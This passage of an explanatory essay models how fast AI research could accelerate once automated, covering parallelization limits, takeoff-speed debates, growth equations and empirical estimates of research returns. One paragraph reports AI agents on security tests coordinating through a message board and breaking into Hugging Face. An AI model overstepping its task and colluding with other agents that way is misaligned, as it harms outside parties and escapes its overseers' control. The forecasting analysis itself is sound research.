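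### Duplicated work and shared blind spots

A factory that doubles its workers, machines and land can at least double its output. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that doubling the inputs to research may not double its output. If two teams find the same algorithm, for example, the second discovery adds almost nothing.

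Suppose a field has 1,000 promising ideas, and each copy picks one at random without knowing the others' choices. A thousand copies will test about 632 different ideas, because many will pick the same ideas. Five thousand copies will test about 993, leaving only about seven for any additional copies to add.

A coordinator could prevent this by giving each copy a different idea, but coordination takes work too. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) cites Brooks's law, a software engineering rule that the work of communicating grows with the square of the team's size. A team of 1,000 has about 500,000 pairs of people who might need to talk, and a team of a million has about 500 billion. Managers and written records make most of those conversations unnecessary, but the managers then have to know which results matter to whom.

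Trammell notes that new AI copies can begin with everything the existing ones know, and can share code and experiment logs without years of training. He expects the switch from human to AI researchers to cause a large one-time increase in how many can usefully work together. There is already some evidence that AI agents can organise themselves. Chan and colleagues describe how agents from a group of roughly 1,200, which OpenAI had set to work separately on security tests, coordinated through a makeshift message board and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Research may be harder to organise than a break-in, because it is often unclear in advance what tasks it will involve.

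A deeper problem is that copies of one model tend to like the same ideas and make the same mistakes. Trammell remarks that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. A standard result in statistics shows how severe the problem can be. Suppose that n copies each judge how promising an idea is, and that the errors of any two copies have a correlation of ρ. The average of their judgements is then only as accurate as the average of

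n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, a million copies are worth two independent judges, and if ρ is 0.1, they are worth ten.

This result applies to copies that all judge the same question. Copies that run different experiments each produce new information, but none will run an experiment that they all wrongly consider pointless. Trammell calls the present lack of variety a severe limitation. He expects companies to overcome it eventually, because they can alter a neural network far more easily than a human brain, and AI teams might then think more diversely than human ones. Greenblatt and Lifland base their estimates for a large AI workforce on the assumption that developers have solved this problem, which remains unsolved.

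### Steps that have to follow one another

Even perfectly coordinated researchers with different ideas can't do everything at once. A researcher often has to see the result of one experiment before designing the next. Amdahl's law, which *The Novelty Bottleneck* borrows from computer science, gives the limit. If a share s of a project consists of steps that must follow one another, and n workers divide the rest evenly, the project finishes

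1 ÷ (s + (1 − s)/n)

times faster than it would with one worker. If s is 5%, a hundred workers finish about 17 times faster and a thousand finish 19.6 times faster. No number of workers can finish more than 20 times faster.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* also mentions a counterpoint, Gustafson's law. People with more workers often take on a larger task instead of finishing the same one sooner. An AI laboratory could likewise use its copies to run thousands of projects side by side. This helps when the results can be combined, as when one team improves the training data and another speeds up the code, but less when every improvement depends on the one before.

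Trammell develops this point in a July 2026 paper, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*. The usual growth models let λ be below 1, but they still imply that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell considers this implausible. He imagines a robot factory whose owners want to build robots more cheaply. No number of today's engineers would double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to identify, carry out and test changes, probably over several rounds.

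He therefore adds another quantity to the model, parallelization technology, which is the tools and methods that let researchers divide up work, do it at the same time and combine the results. Examples include software that coordinates a team of AI agents and a simulator that lets engineers test many changes to a factory at once. In his model, either the number of researchers or the parallelization technology limits progress, whichever is scarcer.

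Suppose a laboratory's tools allow at most 50,000 researchers to work together productively. If the laboratory goes from 1,000 researchers to a million, and λ is 0.5 up to the limit, progress becomes about 7 times faster, compared with about 32 times without the limit. The other 950,000 copies add nothing until the tools improve.

Progress after that depends on how quickly the limit rises. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the usual models are right. If it improves more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than technology in general, Trammell finds that progress still accelerates explosively, but later. If it improves just fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation can speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

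Trammell's factory example is convincing evidence that a limit exists, but it doesn't show where the limit lies for AI research. A limit of 50,000 researchers would matter a great deal in the first week, while a limit of 50 million might not matter for some time. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held technology back more than a shortage of ways to use them, so history may offer little guidance. He suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed period, to see at what group size extra agents mostly repeat one another's work.

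### Faster and better researchers

The penalties described so far come from adding researchers. A company could instead use its chips to run fewer copies at higher speed. Each copy would then finish a chain of reasoning sooner, without adding colleagues whom it must consult or whose work it might repeat.

Suppose a company with 1,000 human researchers has enough chips to run a million copies at human speed, but instead runs 20,000 copies at fifty times human speed. If λ is 0.5, having twenty times as many researchers makes progress about 4.5 times faster, and their higher speed multiplies this by 50, for a total of about 220. A million copies at human speed would make progress only about 32 times faster. The advantage of running fewer, faster copies would be smaller in practice, because the experiments would not run fifty times faster too. Chips also tend to do less total work when each copy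 runs at high speed.

Greenblatt and Lifland use three imaginary companies to guess at the combined effect. NormalCorp has 4,000 staff and one year to make progress. SlowCorp has 800 staff, none better than today's median researcher, and one week. AutomatedCorp has 200,000 staff, all as good as the best in the world, and fifty years, representing one calendar year of work at fifty times human speed. All three have the same total computing power. Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieved. Moving from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp should then speed up progress at least tenfold, and his best guess is about twentyfold.

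The comparison is meant for people who believe that SlowCorp would achieve very little but AutomatedCorp would hardly outperform NormalCorp. They would have to explain why extra labour stops being useful at roughly the amount today's companies happen to have. Greenblatt imagines aliens who think fifty times more slowly than we do. Our ordinary laboratories would look like AutomatedCorp to them, and they might be just as confident that faster researchers would make little difference.

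His guess of a twentyfold speedup is already much lower than the extra staff and speed alone would suggest. With a λ of 0.3, fifty times as many staff would make progress 3.2 times faster, and working fifty times as fast would raise that to 160 times if nothing else slowed the work. He presumably guessed 20 rather than 160 because the supply of computing power is fixed. Twentyfold is still a guess about companies that have never existed. SlowCorp might do badly partly because people can barely start a project in a week, and AutomatedCorp would gain less from having fifty years instead of one than SlowCorp would from having a year instead of a week.

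Making researchers better also avoids the penalty for adding more of them, because better judgement about experiments adds nobody to coordinate. *Does AI speed up research?* concludes from the apple-picking model that research taste, the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing, becomes more important once the easy improvements are gone. In a conversation published by Epoch AI, Trammell suggests that larger neural networks could partly replace larger teams. A company might have one mind four times the size instead of four employees who each understand only part of the project.

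But copying a strong researcher does not by itself produce a better one. When a system first matches a laboratory's best researchers, the laboratory gains by having researchers of that quality in place of average ones, though Greenblatt and Lifland acknowledge that a few excellent people may matter much more than a large number of them. Most of the gain in quality would have to come from later systems, while the gain in numbers and some of the gain in speed would be immediate.

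### Why the jump might never come on a single day

The comparison so far has been with a laboratory that has only human researchers. But by the time a system matches the best researchers, weaker systems will have been doing part of the work for years, so some of the speed-up will already have happened.

The AI theorist Yudkowsky and the economist Hanson debated this in a series of blog posts in 2008. Yudkowsky argued that a self-improving system could race ahead of the rest of the world. Hanson expected progress to come from many small improvements by many groups, who would adopt one another's advances, so no single project would get far ahead. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes that Hanson expected the first human-level AIs to be uploaded human brains, which now looks less likely than it did then. The AI researcher Paul Christiano revived some of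 Hanson's arguments and added others in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*.

Christiano argues that a worse version of any technology is easier to build than the finished one. If a slightly worse AI system is nearly as useful, somebody will build it first, and it will already have changed the world when the better one arrives. He considers nuclear weapons the biggest exception. In his version of a slow takeoff, the world economy doubles within a four-year period before it doubles within any single year, which is still extremely fast by historical standards.

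The same reasoning applies inside an AI laboratory. Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers, and its AI systems are equivalent to another 100 in the first year, 1,000 in the second, and ten times as many each year until they reach a million in the fifth. If λ is 0.5, progress is 1.05 times as fast as with people alone in the first year, then 1.4, 3.3, 10 and 32 times as fast. Progress ends up as fast as if the million copies had arrived overnight, but its speed never increases much more than threefold in a single year.

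Another reason to expect a smooth handover is that a company will start using AI systems for a task as soon as they do it slightly better or more cheaply than people. At that point, progress should be only slightly faster than before. If AI systems could do the task far faster than people, an earlier and weaker version would probably have taken it over already.

Both arguments assume that usefulness rises steadily with ability. The usual counterexample is that human brains are only about three times larger than those of chimpanzees, yet people built a technological civilisation and chimpanzees have had almost no economic effect. A small improvement in AI systems might likewise make an enormous difference to what they can do. Christiano answers that evolution never selected chimpanzees for their ability to do science, whereas companies will train weaker AI systems to be as useful as possible.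 *Continuing the takeoffs debate* criticises this answer, but reports only a slight shift towards expecting a very fast takeoff and describes the arguments on both sides as quite speculative.

A more concrete reason for a sharp rise is that research projects have many steps. Suppose a project has 50 steps, and a mistake in any of them ruins the result. A system that gets each step right 90% of the time completes about one project in 200. At 99% it completes 60% of projects, and at 99.9% it completes 95%. Below a certain level of reliability, people have to check nearly everything, so the company can only use as many copies as they have time to check. Above that level, the main limit is the number of chips.

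Choosing what to work on could create a similar threshold. Hyperdimensional's essay, written when coding was already largely automated at the leading companies, observes that models often fail completely to produce interesting hypotheses and research agendas. If that ability is what makes the best researchers valuable, millions of copies without it might add much less than the first ones that have it. But the essay also suggests that models may not need it, since a brilliant person could direct a large number of automated junior researchers. That would favour Christiano's view, because weaker systems could then speed up research before they could do the whole job.

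Weaker systems could also help with the 50-step project. The system that gets 90% of steps right completes only one project in 200, but it completes 59% of five-step pieces, and people can put the pieces together. How sudden the change feels then depends on how fast reliability improves. Chan and colleagues report that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete has doubled about every three months since 2024. If that growth came entirely from fewer mistakes per step, systems would go from getting 90% of steps right to 99% in about ten months.

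That would be much slower than an overnight jump and much faster than most organisations change. Chan and colleagues also cite Anthropic's own figures, which show a similarly steep rise. The share of the company's research and development work that AI systems completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% to 26% within about half a year in 2026. Davidson and colleagues add that training a new frontier model takes about three months, so researchers would probably see a ten-month rise as a few distinct steps, one with each new model release.

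## How harder search and a growing workforce combine

Economists have a single equation that combines the growing AI workforce with the growing difficulty of finding improvements. It shows under what conditions one outweighs the other.

### The growth equation

Charles Jones introduced the equation in 1995 to explain economic growth. Chan and colleagues apply it to AI software:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ.

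The left side is the speed at which software quality, A, rises. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of A, which is A^(−β) × E^λ if we ignore a constant that only sets the unit of time. A 1% rise in research effort, E, raises this growth rate by λ%, and a 1% rise in A lowers it by β%.

While people do the research, E grows only if companies hire more researchers. If λ is 0.7 and β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate, and a laboratory needs about 2.7 times as many researchers to keep its old pace, since 2.7^0.7 is about 2.

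With full automation, each doubling of A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so E rises in proportion to A. Writing E = kA and substituting gives

growth rate of A = k^λ × A^(λ−β).

The constant k^λ sets the pace at the start. The exponent λ − β determines how the pace changes afterwards.

### What r determines

Each doubling of A multiplies the pace by 2^(λ−β). Let r be λ/β. If r is above 1, the workforce grows faster than the difficulty, and each doubling takes less time than the last. If r is exactly 1, the two effects cancel and A keeps doubling at regular intervals. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

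The parameter r is also the number of doublings of A that one doubling of research effort produces in the long run. If r is 1.4, doubling effort eventually produces 1.4 doublings of A. When the researchers are human, this rise in A doesn't increase research effort, but under full automation it adds 1.4 further doublings of effort, more than the one that produced it. If r is 0.7, full automation adds only 0.7 of a doubling of effort in return for the first.

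In the special case of blind search with a Pareto tail, twice as many independent draws produce twice as many successes, so λ is 1. β equals the tail exponent α, so r is 1/α. Progress slows down when α is 2 (r = 0.5) and speeds up when α is 0.5 (r = 2). The boundary is at α = 1, where one idea in 100 is worth more than 100 and one in 1,000 is worth more than 1,000. With an exponential tail, r always eventually falls below 1.

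### The same r at two different speeds

Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are averages of estimates from past data. The first doubling of A takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace of improvement in training efficiency. Since λ − β is 0.39, each doubling multiplies the pace by about 1.31, and the next one takes 76% as long. The second doubling takes 3.4 months and the third 2.6. After about 8.5 doublings, which take about 17 months in total, the pace is ten times its starting level, and what was once a year's worth of progress takes about five weeks.

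This example starts at today's pace and covers only the acceleration that follows, not any initial jump from suddenly running millions of copies.

The value of λ is also unusual, since economists normally assume it is at most 1. Perhaps AI researchers help one another more than they get in one another's way. The estimate may also include the effect of computing power, which grew alongside the workforce.

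Halving both exponents leaves r unchanged but slows the acceleration considerably.

| | Original exponents | Both exponents halved |
|---|---|---|
| λ and β | 1.40 and 1.01 | 0.70 and 0.505 |
| r | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Length of each doubling relative to the last | 76% | 87% |
| Rise in A before the pace is tenfold | 370-fold | 130,000-fold |
| Time until the pace is tenfold | 17 months | 32 months |

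r gives the direction of change and the difference between λ and β gives its speed, so two people who agree on r can still disagree by years about when progress becomes very fast.

### Fast progress with r below 1

Now suppose that λ is 0.7 and β is 1, so r is 0.7 and progress slows after full automation. Suppose also that the arrival of AI researchers immediately makes progress ten times faster. At this λ, a 27-fold rise in research effort would be enough.

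The pace falls in proportion to A^(−0.3), so it returns to the old level when A has risen by a factor of 10^(1/0.3), or about 2,150. That is 11 doublings, which would have taken about 50 months at the old pace of one every 4.5 months but now take about 20 months. Much of the gain comes early, with about 23 months' worth of progress at the old pace in the first four months and 41 months' worth in the first year. After 20 months, progress is slower than before automation unless the company adds chips.

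An r below 1 therefore does not by itself rule out a fast takeoff, but much depends on the size of the initial jump. If progress had only doubled in speed, A would have risen tenfold before the pace returned to its old level, and the company would have made 15 months of progress in 11 months.

### Yudkowsky's keyhole

In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), a blog post from his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky argues that a process that improves itself should "either flatline or blow up". Human brains have stayed about the same while the technology they produce has grown roughly exponentially, so he thinks it would be odd for growth to keep the same shape once the researchers themselves start to improve. In his view, progress could pass through the "soft takeoff keyhole" between petering out and exploding only if returns diminished at exactly the right rate.

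The growth equation supports part of this. The pace stays constant only if λ and β are exactly equal. If λ is larger than β, A becomes infinite in a finite time under the equation, after about 19 months in Chan and colleagues' example.

Close to the boundary, though, neither outcome looks much like Yudkowsky's description. In the example with r at 0.7, progress slows but never flatlines, because A eventually grows in proportion to elapsed time to the power 3.3. If λ exceeds β by only 0.05, and the first doubling again takes 4.5 months, the growth rate takes ten years to rise tenfold. By then A would have grown by a factor of 10^20, which is probably more than software can improve.

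Let's call a takeoff soft if its pace stays within a factor of two of its starting value. The range of r that produces a soft takeoff narrows as the total rise in A gets larger. With λ at 0.7, a 1,000-fold rise in A is soft for any r between about 0.88 and 1.17, while a trillionfold rise requires r between 0.97 and 1.04. Given how uncertain estimates of r are, the first range is wide enough that a soft takeoff would not be a great coincidence.

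Yudkowsky also had clock time in mind. In a comment under *Hard Takeoff*, he summed up his argument as a prediction that AI "will not hit the human timescale keyhole", so it would seem to us either stuck or explosively fast. The value of r can't establish this, because a process with a constant pace could double A every hour or every decade. One reader made this objection at the time. Another pointed out that people would do all the early work, which ties at least the start of the process to a human timescale. The worked examples support that second point, since they start from a doubling time that human researchers set, and progress takes more than a year to become ten times faster. A very large initial jump from copies would weaken the second reader's point.

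### How far software can improve

The growth equation lets A rise forever, but real software can improve only so far. No program could make a pocket calculator perform as well as a human expert, for example. So r must eventually fall below 1, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden try to estimate how much further software can improve.

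They start by assuming that the first AI system able to automate AI research takes about 10^28 arithmetic operations to train. For comparison, they use an estimate of 10^24 for the operations a human brain performs while learning over a lifetime. Such a system would learn 10,000 times less efficiently than a person, though they allow for a gap of anywhere from 100 to a million times.

They then ask how far human learning is from the best possible. Brains receive very little data for their size. If the rules for training language models applied to them, a model with a better balance of data and size could match a brain with 10 to 100,000 times less computation. Experts also spend only a small part of their lives studying relevant material, which might account for another factor of 3 to 10, and better teaching material might add a factor of 3 to 300. Other gains come from removing biological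 limits on the learning algorithm, since signals in the brain travel slowly and each connection can adjust only to what happens nearby.

Multiplying these guesses gives a limit between 10^4 and 10^14 times above human learning. Forethought cuts the upper figure to 10^10 because some of the gains may overlap. Once the gap between AI and human learning is included, the possible improvement is 10^6 to 10^16 times. AI developers' effective computing power, which combines chips and software, has recently grown about tenfold a year, so this range corresponds to 6 to 16 years of progress at that rate.

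The first part of the estimate has some support, because humans learn with about 10^24 operations, if that figure is right. The second part is a product of guesses. Davidson and Houlden call the distance to the limit a massive uncertainty and acknowledge that the gains would be far larger than any measured so far.

Progress might also stop much earlier. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord distinguishes the limit of intelligence itself from several lower ceilings. The best possible neural network might perform far worse than the best possible algorithm on the same chips. Training data might lack what a system needs to learn certain skills. An AI system might have weaknesses that prevent it from finding the next improvement. Two intelligence explosions could therefore end at different levels, and both could fall far short of perfect reasoning.

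### A simulation of the whole process

Forethought combines the growth equation with a ceiling. In its scenario, a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times faster, while its stock of chips stays fixed. The simulation draws four inputs at random from the ranges below and calculates how long each doubling of software takes.

| Input | Low | Median | High |
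|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| r at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limit, in years of recent progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Returns to parallel effort, λ | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The low values of λ already account for scarce computing power. Davidson and Houlden start with 0.6 to account for duplicated work, then halve it because they attribute only half of software progress to research labour.

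Davidson and Houlden compare several estimates of the initial speed-up. Five AI researchers gave answers that imply software progress about 10 times faster when asked directly, and 28 times faster when asked about each source of the speed-up separately. In a simple growth model, having 30 times as many researchers makes progress 2.8 times faster, and having them think 30 times faster multiplies that by 5.5, for a total of about 15 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8 times, partly because weaker AI systems would already have found some of the easy improvements.

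As software improves, r falls by the same amount with every doubling and reaches zero at the limit. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings to the limit, and progress begins to slow. Even before that, acceleration is weak. With the median inputs, the first doubling raises the pace by only about 3.5%, so most of the speed comes from the initial eightfold jump.

The simulation gives these probabilities:

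| AI progress at the recent pace | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

These are years of total AI progress, from chips and software together. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently contributed half of the total, so three years of AI progress require six years of software progress. Fitting ten years of AI progress into one year would require software to improve about 20 times faster than before for the whole year. It would also require a limit more than ten years of AI progress away, which occurs in only 60% of the draws.

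In the earlier example with r at 0.7, the first year produced 41 months of software progress. The same conversion reduces that to about 20 months of AI progress if the number of chips is fixed, which is borderline for a fast takeoff. With an initial speed-up of 32 instead of 10, the same λ and β would give about 21 months of AI progress in the first four months, which is clearly a fast takeoff.

Davidson and Houlden also ran a version in which AI systems take over research gradually. The chance of three years of progress in one year was again about 60%, but the chance of ten years rose to 32%. They attribute the increase to different inputs, since this version starts earlier, with a median r of 1.7 and more room for improvement. Allowing for the time needed to train new models hardly changed the probabilities.

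They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in the exact numbers, which seems right. The 60% chance that progress accelerates after the initial jump, for example, follows directly from the range they chose for r. The simulation is more useful for showing which inputs matter. A threefold speed-up over a year requires only a plausible initial jump that doesn't fade too quickly, whereas a tenfold speed-up also needs high returns and a distant ceiling.

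### The time it takes to go round the loop

In the growth equation, every small gain in A enlarges the workforce at once, but Ord points out that real AI systems can't help with the next round of improvement until somebody has designed, trained and deployed them. He calls the time for one round the generation time. If it can't fall below some minimum, only a limited number of rounds fit into any finite period, and each adds a finite amount to A. A then can't become infinite in a finite time, however large r is.

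With Chan and colleagues' numbers, continuous feedback raises A about 1,900-fold in 18 months and to infinity a month later. If each new generation of AI researchers instead takes three months to arrive, and their ability and number stay fixed in the meantime, A rises only 18-fold in 18 months. It reaches about 110 times its starting value after 24 months and 2,000 times after 30. A no longer goes to infinity, but progress still accelerates dramatically, with the last six months bringing about 19 months of progress at the old pace.

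Ord proves that A can reach infinity at a fixed date only if the generation times shrink so quickly that their sum is finite and the gains add up without limit. Solomonoff's rounds, each half as long as the one before, meet the first condition. Rounds that take a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on do not, because their total length grows without limit. The size of each gain matters much less. If the rounds shorten fast enough, gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on are sufficient, but even enormous gains can't make up for rounds that shorten too slowly.

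He considers it very unlikely that companies could shorten the rounds towards zero. An AI system may be able to rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but that software is only a small part of what makes the system good at research. Improvements to pre-training take months, and some improvements to chip manufacturing take decades.

Ord therefore suggests a path with four phases. Progress starts at a steady human pace, then accelerates as AI systems take over and the rounds get shorter. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, progress settles at a much faster but steady machine pace, before levelling off near a ceiling. On this path, an equation that predicts infinity might describe the acceleration well and still be wrong about what follows.

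None of this makes a fast takeoff unlikely, and Ord stresses that even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring many of the same dangers.

### Disputes about the form of the equation

The growth equation raises A to a fixed power, which Ord considers one choice among many. If dA/dt were proportional to A × log(A), growth would be faster than any exponential but would never reach infinity at a fixed date. This could happen if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the total number grew, in proportion to its logarithm. (Ord also uses the letter r differently, for the exponent 1 + λ − β. Both versions of r are above 1 in the same cases, but his would change in the example with halved exponents.)

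If the form of the equation is unknown, measurements over a limited range can't show how the process ends. Suppose an AI system's capability grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. Under the standard equation, this acceleration implies that capability becomes infinite at a fixed date. But if the monthly rate keeps rising by ten percentage points, capability always stays finite. Returns that look poor now could also improve later. Ord still counts measured returns as evidence, but also suggests tracking how they change and how short the rounds of improvement can get.

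A more immediate dispute is whether E rises in proportion to A. It does if A measures how cheaply a company can run AI researchers of a given quality. But Chan and colleagues use estimates of λ and β that come from training efficiency, which mainly gives a company better researchers. They treat doubling A as equivalent to doubling the workforce in either case, and call this assumption potentially questionable.

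If each doubling of training efficiency (A) is worth m doublings of research effort (E), then E is proportional to A^m and the growth rate is proportional to A^(mλ−β). Progress accelerates if r is above 1/m, so the threshold is 1 only if m is 1.

Forethought puts m at about 2, based on small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity. The threshold for r would then be 0.5, and progress in the example with r at 0.7 would speed up instead of fading. If a company used its gains only to run more copies, m might be as low as 0.5, because training a model four times as efficiently may only halve the cost of running it. The threshold would then be 2, and progress in Chan and colleagues' example would slow down. Davidson and Houlden include their adjustment for m in r itself, so their values of r are not directly comparable with those from raw data.

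There is also disagreement about whether a rise in A amounts to a rise in intelligence. Ord calls the usual model a "labour explosion" because it describes a growing number of workers. He thinks it may understate what could happen, because AI systems could also make themselves smarter. But he also notes that unlimited computing power might not make current AI systems good at tasks where nobody can reliably score the answers. In that case A could rise enormously while the systems remained weak at some parts of research, and E would no longer rise as fast as A.

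## How much progress a unit of research effort has bought

Economists estimate r by comparing how fast a technology improved with how fast the research effort behind it grew. These estimates come from fields in which people did the research. Nobody can yet measure r for AI systems that do all of it.

Suppose a technology improves by 10% a year for twenty years, while the number of researchers working on it rises from 1,000 to 4,000. Research productivity, which economists define as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers, has fallen by three quarters. But the technology is 6.7 times better, which is 2.75 doublings, while the number of researchers has doubled twice. Each doubling of researchers came with about 1.4 doublings of the technology, so r is about 1.4. If this had been AI software with fully automated research, progress would have accelerated, even though each gain took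 more effort than the last.

Dividing one growth rate by the other gives the right answer on a steady path, where effort and technology both grow at constant rates. In the growth equation, the growth rate of A stays constant only if the drag from a rising A exactly cancels the push from a rising E, so β times the growth rate of A must equal λ times the growth rate of E. Rearranging gives

r = λ/β = growth rate of A ÷ growth rate of E.

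This calculation needs only two numbers, which makes it popular where data are scarce. Away from a steady path it can be badly wrong.

### Chips, crops, drugs and the whole economy

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known evidence that research is getting harder. It compares research effort with its results in several industries and in the United States economy as a whole. For decades, the number of components that fit on a computer chip doubled about every two years (Moore's law). Each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Research productivity also fell by about 5% a year for crop yields and about 3.5% a year for new drugs. In the whole economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s without any lasting rise in growth, and research productivity has fallen about 41-fold.

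We can't tell from these declines whether r is above or below 1. Chip research effort rose 18-fold, or 4.2 doublings, over roughly four decades in which chip density doubled about 20 times, so r was close to 5. For the whole economy, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, calculate from data collected by Bloom and colleagues that productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) grew by 1.41% a year between 1948 and 2014, while research effort grew by 5.15% a year. Dividing the two gives an r of about 0.27. Research productivity fell somewhat faster in chips than in the whole economy, yet r was almost twenty times higher in chips.

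To keep its technology doubling at the same pace, a field must multiply its number of researchers by 2^(1/r) with each doubling. If r is 5, the field needs 15% more researchers for each doubling than for the one before. If r is 0.27, it needs 13 times as many. "Ideas are getting harder to find" means only that this factor is above 1, as it is in both cases. Self-improvement slows down only if the factor is above 2, because under full automation each doubling of A doubles the AI workforce.

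Bloom and colleagues' finding that progress requires increasing research effort is therefore compatible with an acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues note that studies of software and AI algorithms also find that progress would not accelerate with a constant human workforce.

### Whether research productivity has really fallen

Research effort and productivity both grew, but it is less certain that one caused the other. Erdil and colleagues fitted the growth equation to the American data and obtained an r of 0.25, with a standard error of about 0.06, while Bloom and colleagues had found an r of about 0.32. The small standard error depends on assuming that λ is positive, meaning that more research speeds up progress. Without that assumption, Erdil and colleagues could not rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that research effort has no effect on progress.

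Because both series rose very steadily, it is hard to separate the effect of adding researchers from the effect of ideas getting harder to find. Erdil and colleagues calculate that 67 years of figures are worth only about three independent observations for separating λ from β. Most economists would say on other grounds that research raises productivity, which seems reasonable, but these data do little to confirm it. An r of 0.25 might therefore partly reflect two unrelated trends.

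Measuring effort is also difficult. Bloom and colleagues estimate the number of researchers in the economy by dividing spending on intellectual property by the earnings of college-educated men. College graduates were rarer in 1949 than in 2015, and perhaps more able. If the average researcher has become less productive for that reason, effort has grown less than estimated, and r is higher.

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short commentary on the working paper, questions why steady percentage growth should be the benchmark. Raising a yield of 100 by 1% takes one extra unit, but raising a yield of 300 by 1% takes three. Bloom's measure therefore shows falling research productivity when a constant research staff adds one unit every year. This is the case where β is 1 in the growth equation. Bloom and colleagues estimate a β of 3.1 for the whole economy if λ is 1, which means that a constant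 staff's absolute gains shrink too. For AI software, percentages are the right benchmark because the number of AI researchers that a fixed set of chips can run is proportional to A.

*The Rising Returns to R&D* (Ando, Bessen and Wang, 2025) argues more directly that ideas are not getting harder to find. It uses census data on American manufacturers from 1976 to 2018 and finds that research spending now raises a firm's productivity by more than it used to. The paper attributes the economy's weak growth to faster obsolescence. A firm's new idea increasingly makes its rivals' technology outdated, so the firm gains a lot while total productivity rises only a little.

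If they are right, the low r for the whole economy understates how good researchers are at finding ideas, which would weaken the argument from search. It would change forecasts of self-improvement less, because A measures the best software available. A training method that replaces a rival's raises A only by the amount it improves on that method, however much money it makes for its inventor.

### Five kinds of software

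The whole economy includes haircuts and house-building, so it is a poor guide to AI software. Erdil and colleagues also estimated r for five kinds of software. The table's last column gives the factor by which effort must rise with each doubling to keep the pace steady. Progress under full automation would slow if that factor were above 2.

| Software and period | Improvement in efficiency | Measure of effort | Estimate of r | Uncertainty | Rise in effort per doubling |
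|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish), 2013–2024 | 55% a year | Tests of proposed changes | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 | 2.3 times |
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | Doubles every 9 months | Authors of papers | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 | 1.6 times |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | Doubles every 11 months | Authors of papers | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 | 1.5 times |
| Logic solvers, 1997–2018 | Doubles every 2 years | Authors of papers | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 | 1.2 times |
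| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | Doubles every 6.3 years | Authors of papers | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 | 1.9 times |

The ranges in the last four rows are 90% intervals. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, and its figures measure how little practice the system needs. Logic solvers look for a combination of true and false values that makes a formula true. Linear programming finds the best plan within a set of limits, for example the cheapest way to supply a chain of shops.

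Every factor in the last column is above 1, so improvements got harder to find in all five fields. Chess is the only field with a central estimate above 2, and its uncertainty range includes values below 2.

Chess has by far the best data. Contributors to Stockfish, a free chess program, test each proposed change before adopting it. They publish the number of tests run each day and the program's gains in Elo, the standard rating of chess strength. Erdil and colleagues converted these gains into equivalent increases in computing power, using the finding that doubling Stockfish's computing power adds about 99 Elo points. They ended up with 255 measurements of A and daily figures for effort.

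In 2020, the developers added a small neural network to judge positions, and performance jumped. Erdil and colleagues therefore used a statistical model that allows for occasional jumps. Their evidence that testing affects progress is much stronger than the corresponding evidence for the whole economy. If testing made no difference, results like theirs would be very unlikely (p = 0.004).

Chess also shows that dividing the growth rates can mislead. Stockfish's efficiency rose by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%, which gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the fitted value of 0.83. The ratio is too high because Stockfish was not on a steady path. With an r of 0.83, a 23% annual rise in testing can sustain improvement of only about 19% a year in the long run, so the fitted equation implies that Stockfish's progress would eventually slow, whereas the simple ratio implies that it would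 accelerate.

For the other four fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement for each. They started with a deliberately vague assumption that r had a 90% chance of being between about 0.03 and 37, then narrowed the range using the average rate and the growth in the number of authors. Their estimates are mostly close to the simple ratio of growth rates. For computer vision, the two are almost identical, at 1.44 and 1.45. This method would not show whether computer vision was as far from a steady path as Stockfish was.

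Logic solvers are the only field in the table whose whole range lies above 1, but their estimate has the weakest basis. Erdil and colleagues derived the doubling time of two years by combining Moore's law with a remark, in the abstract of a paper on solvers, that algorithms had contributed at least as much to progress as hardware.

In *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a companion article to the paper, Epoch AI gives the chess estimate more weight than the others because its data are better. It treats the result as weak evidence against an explosion if AI research resembles chess programming. Across all the fields, it considers an r above 1 very plausible but doesn't consider the evidence strong. That seems a fair reading, though the evidence is also limited because none of these fields is language modelling.

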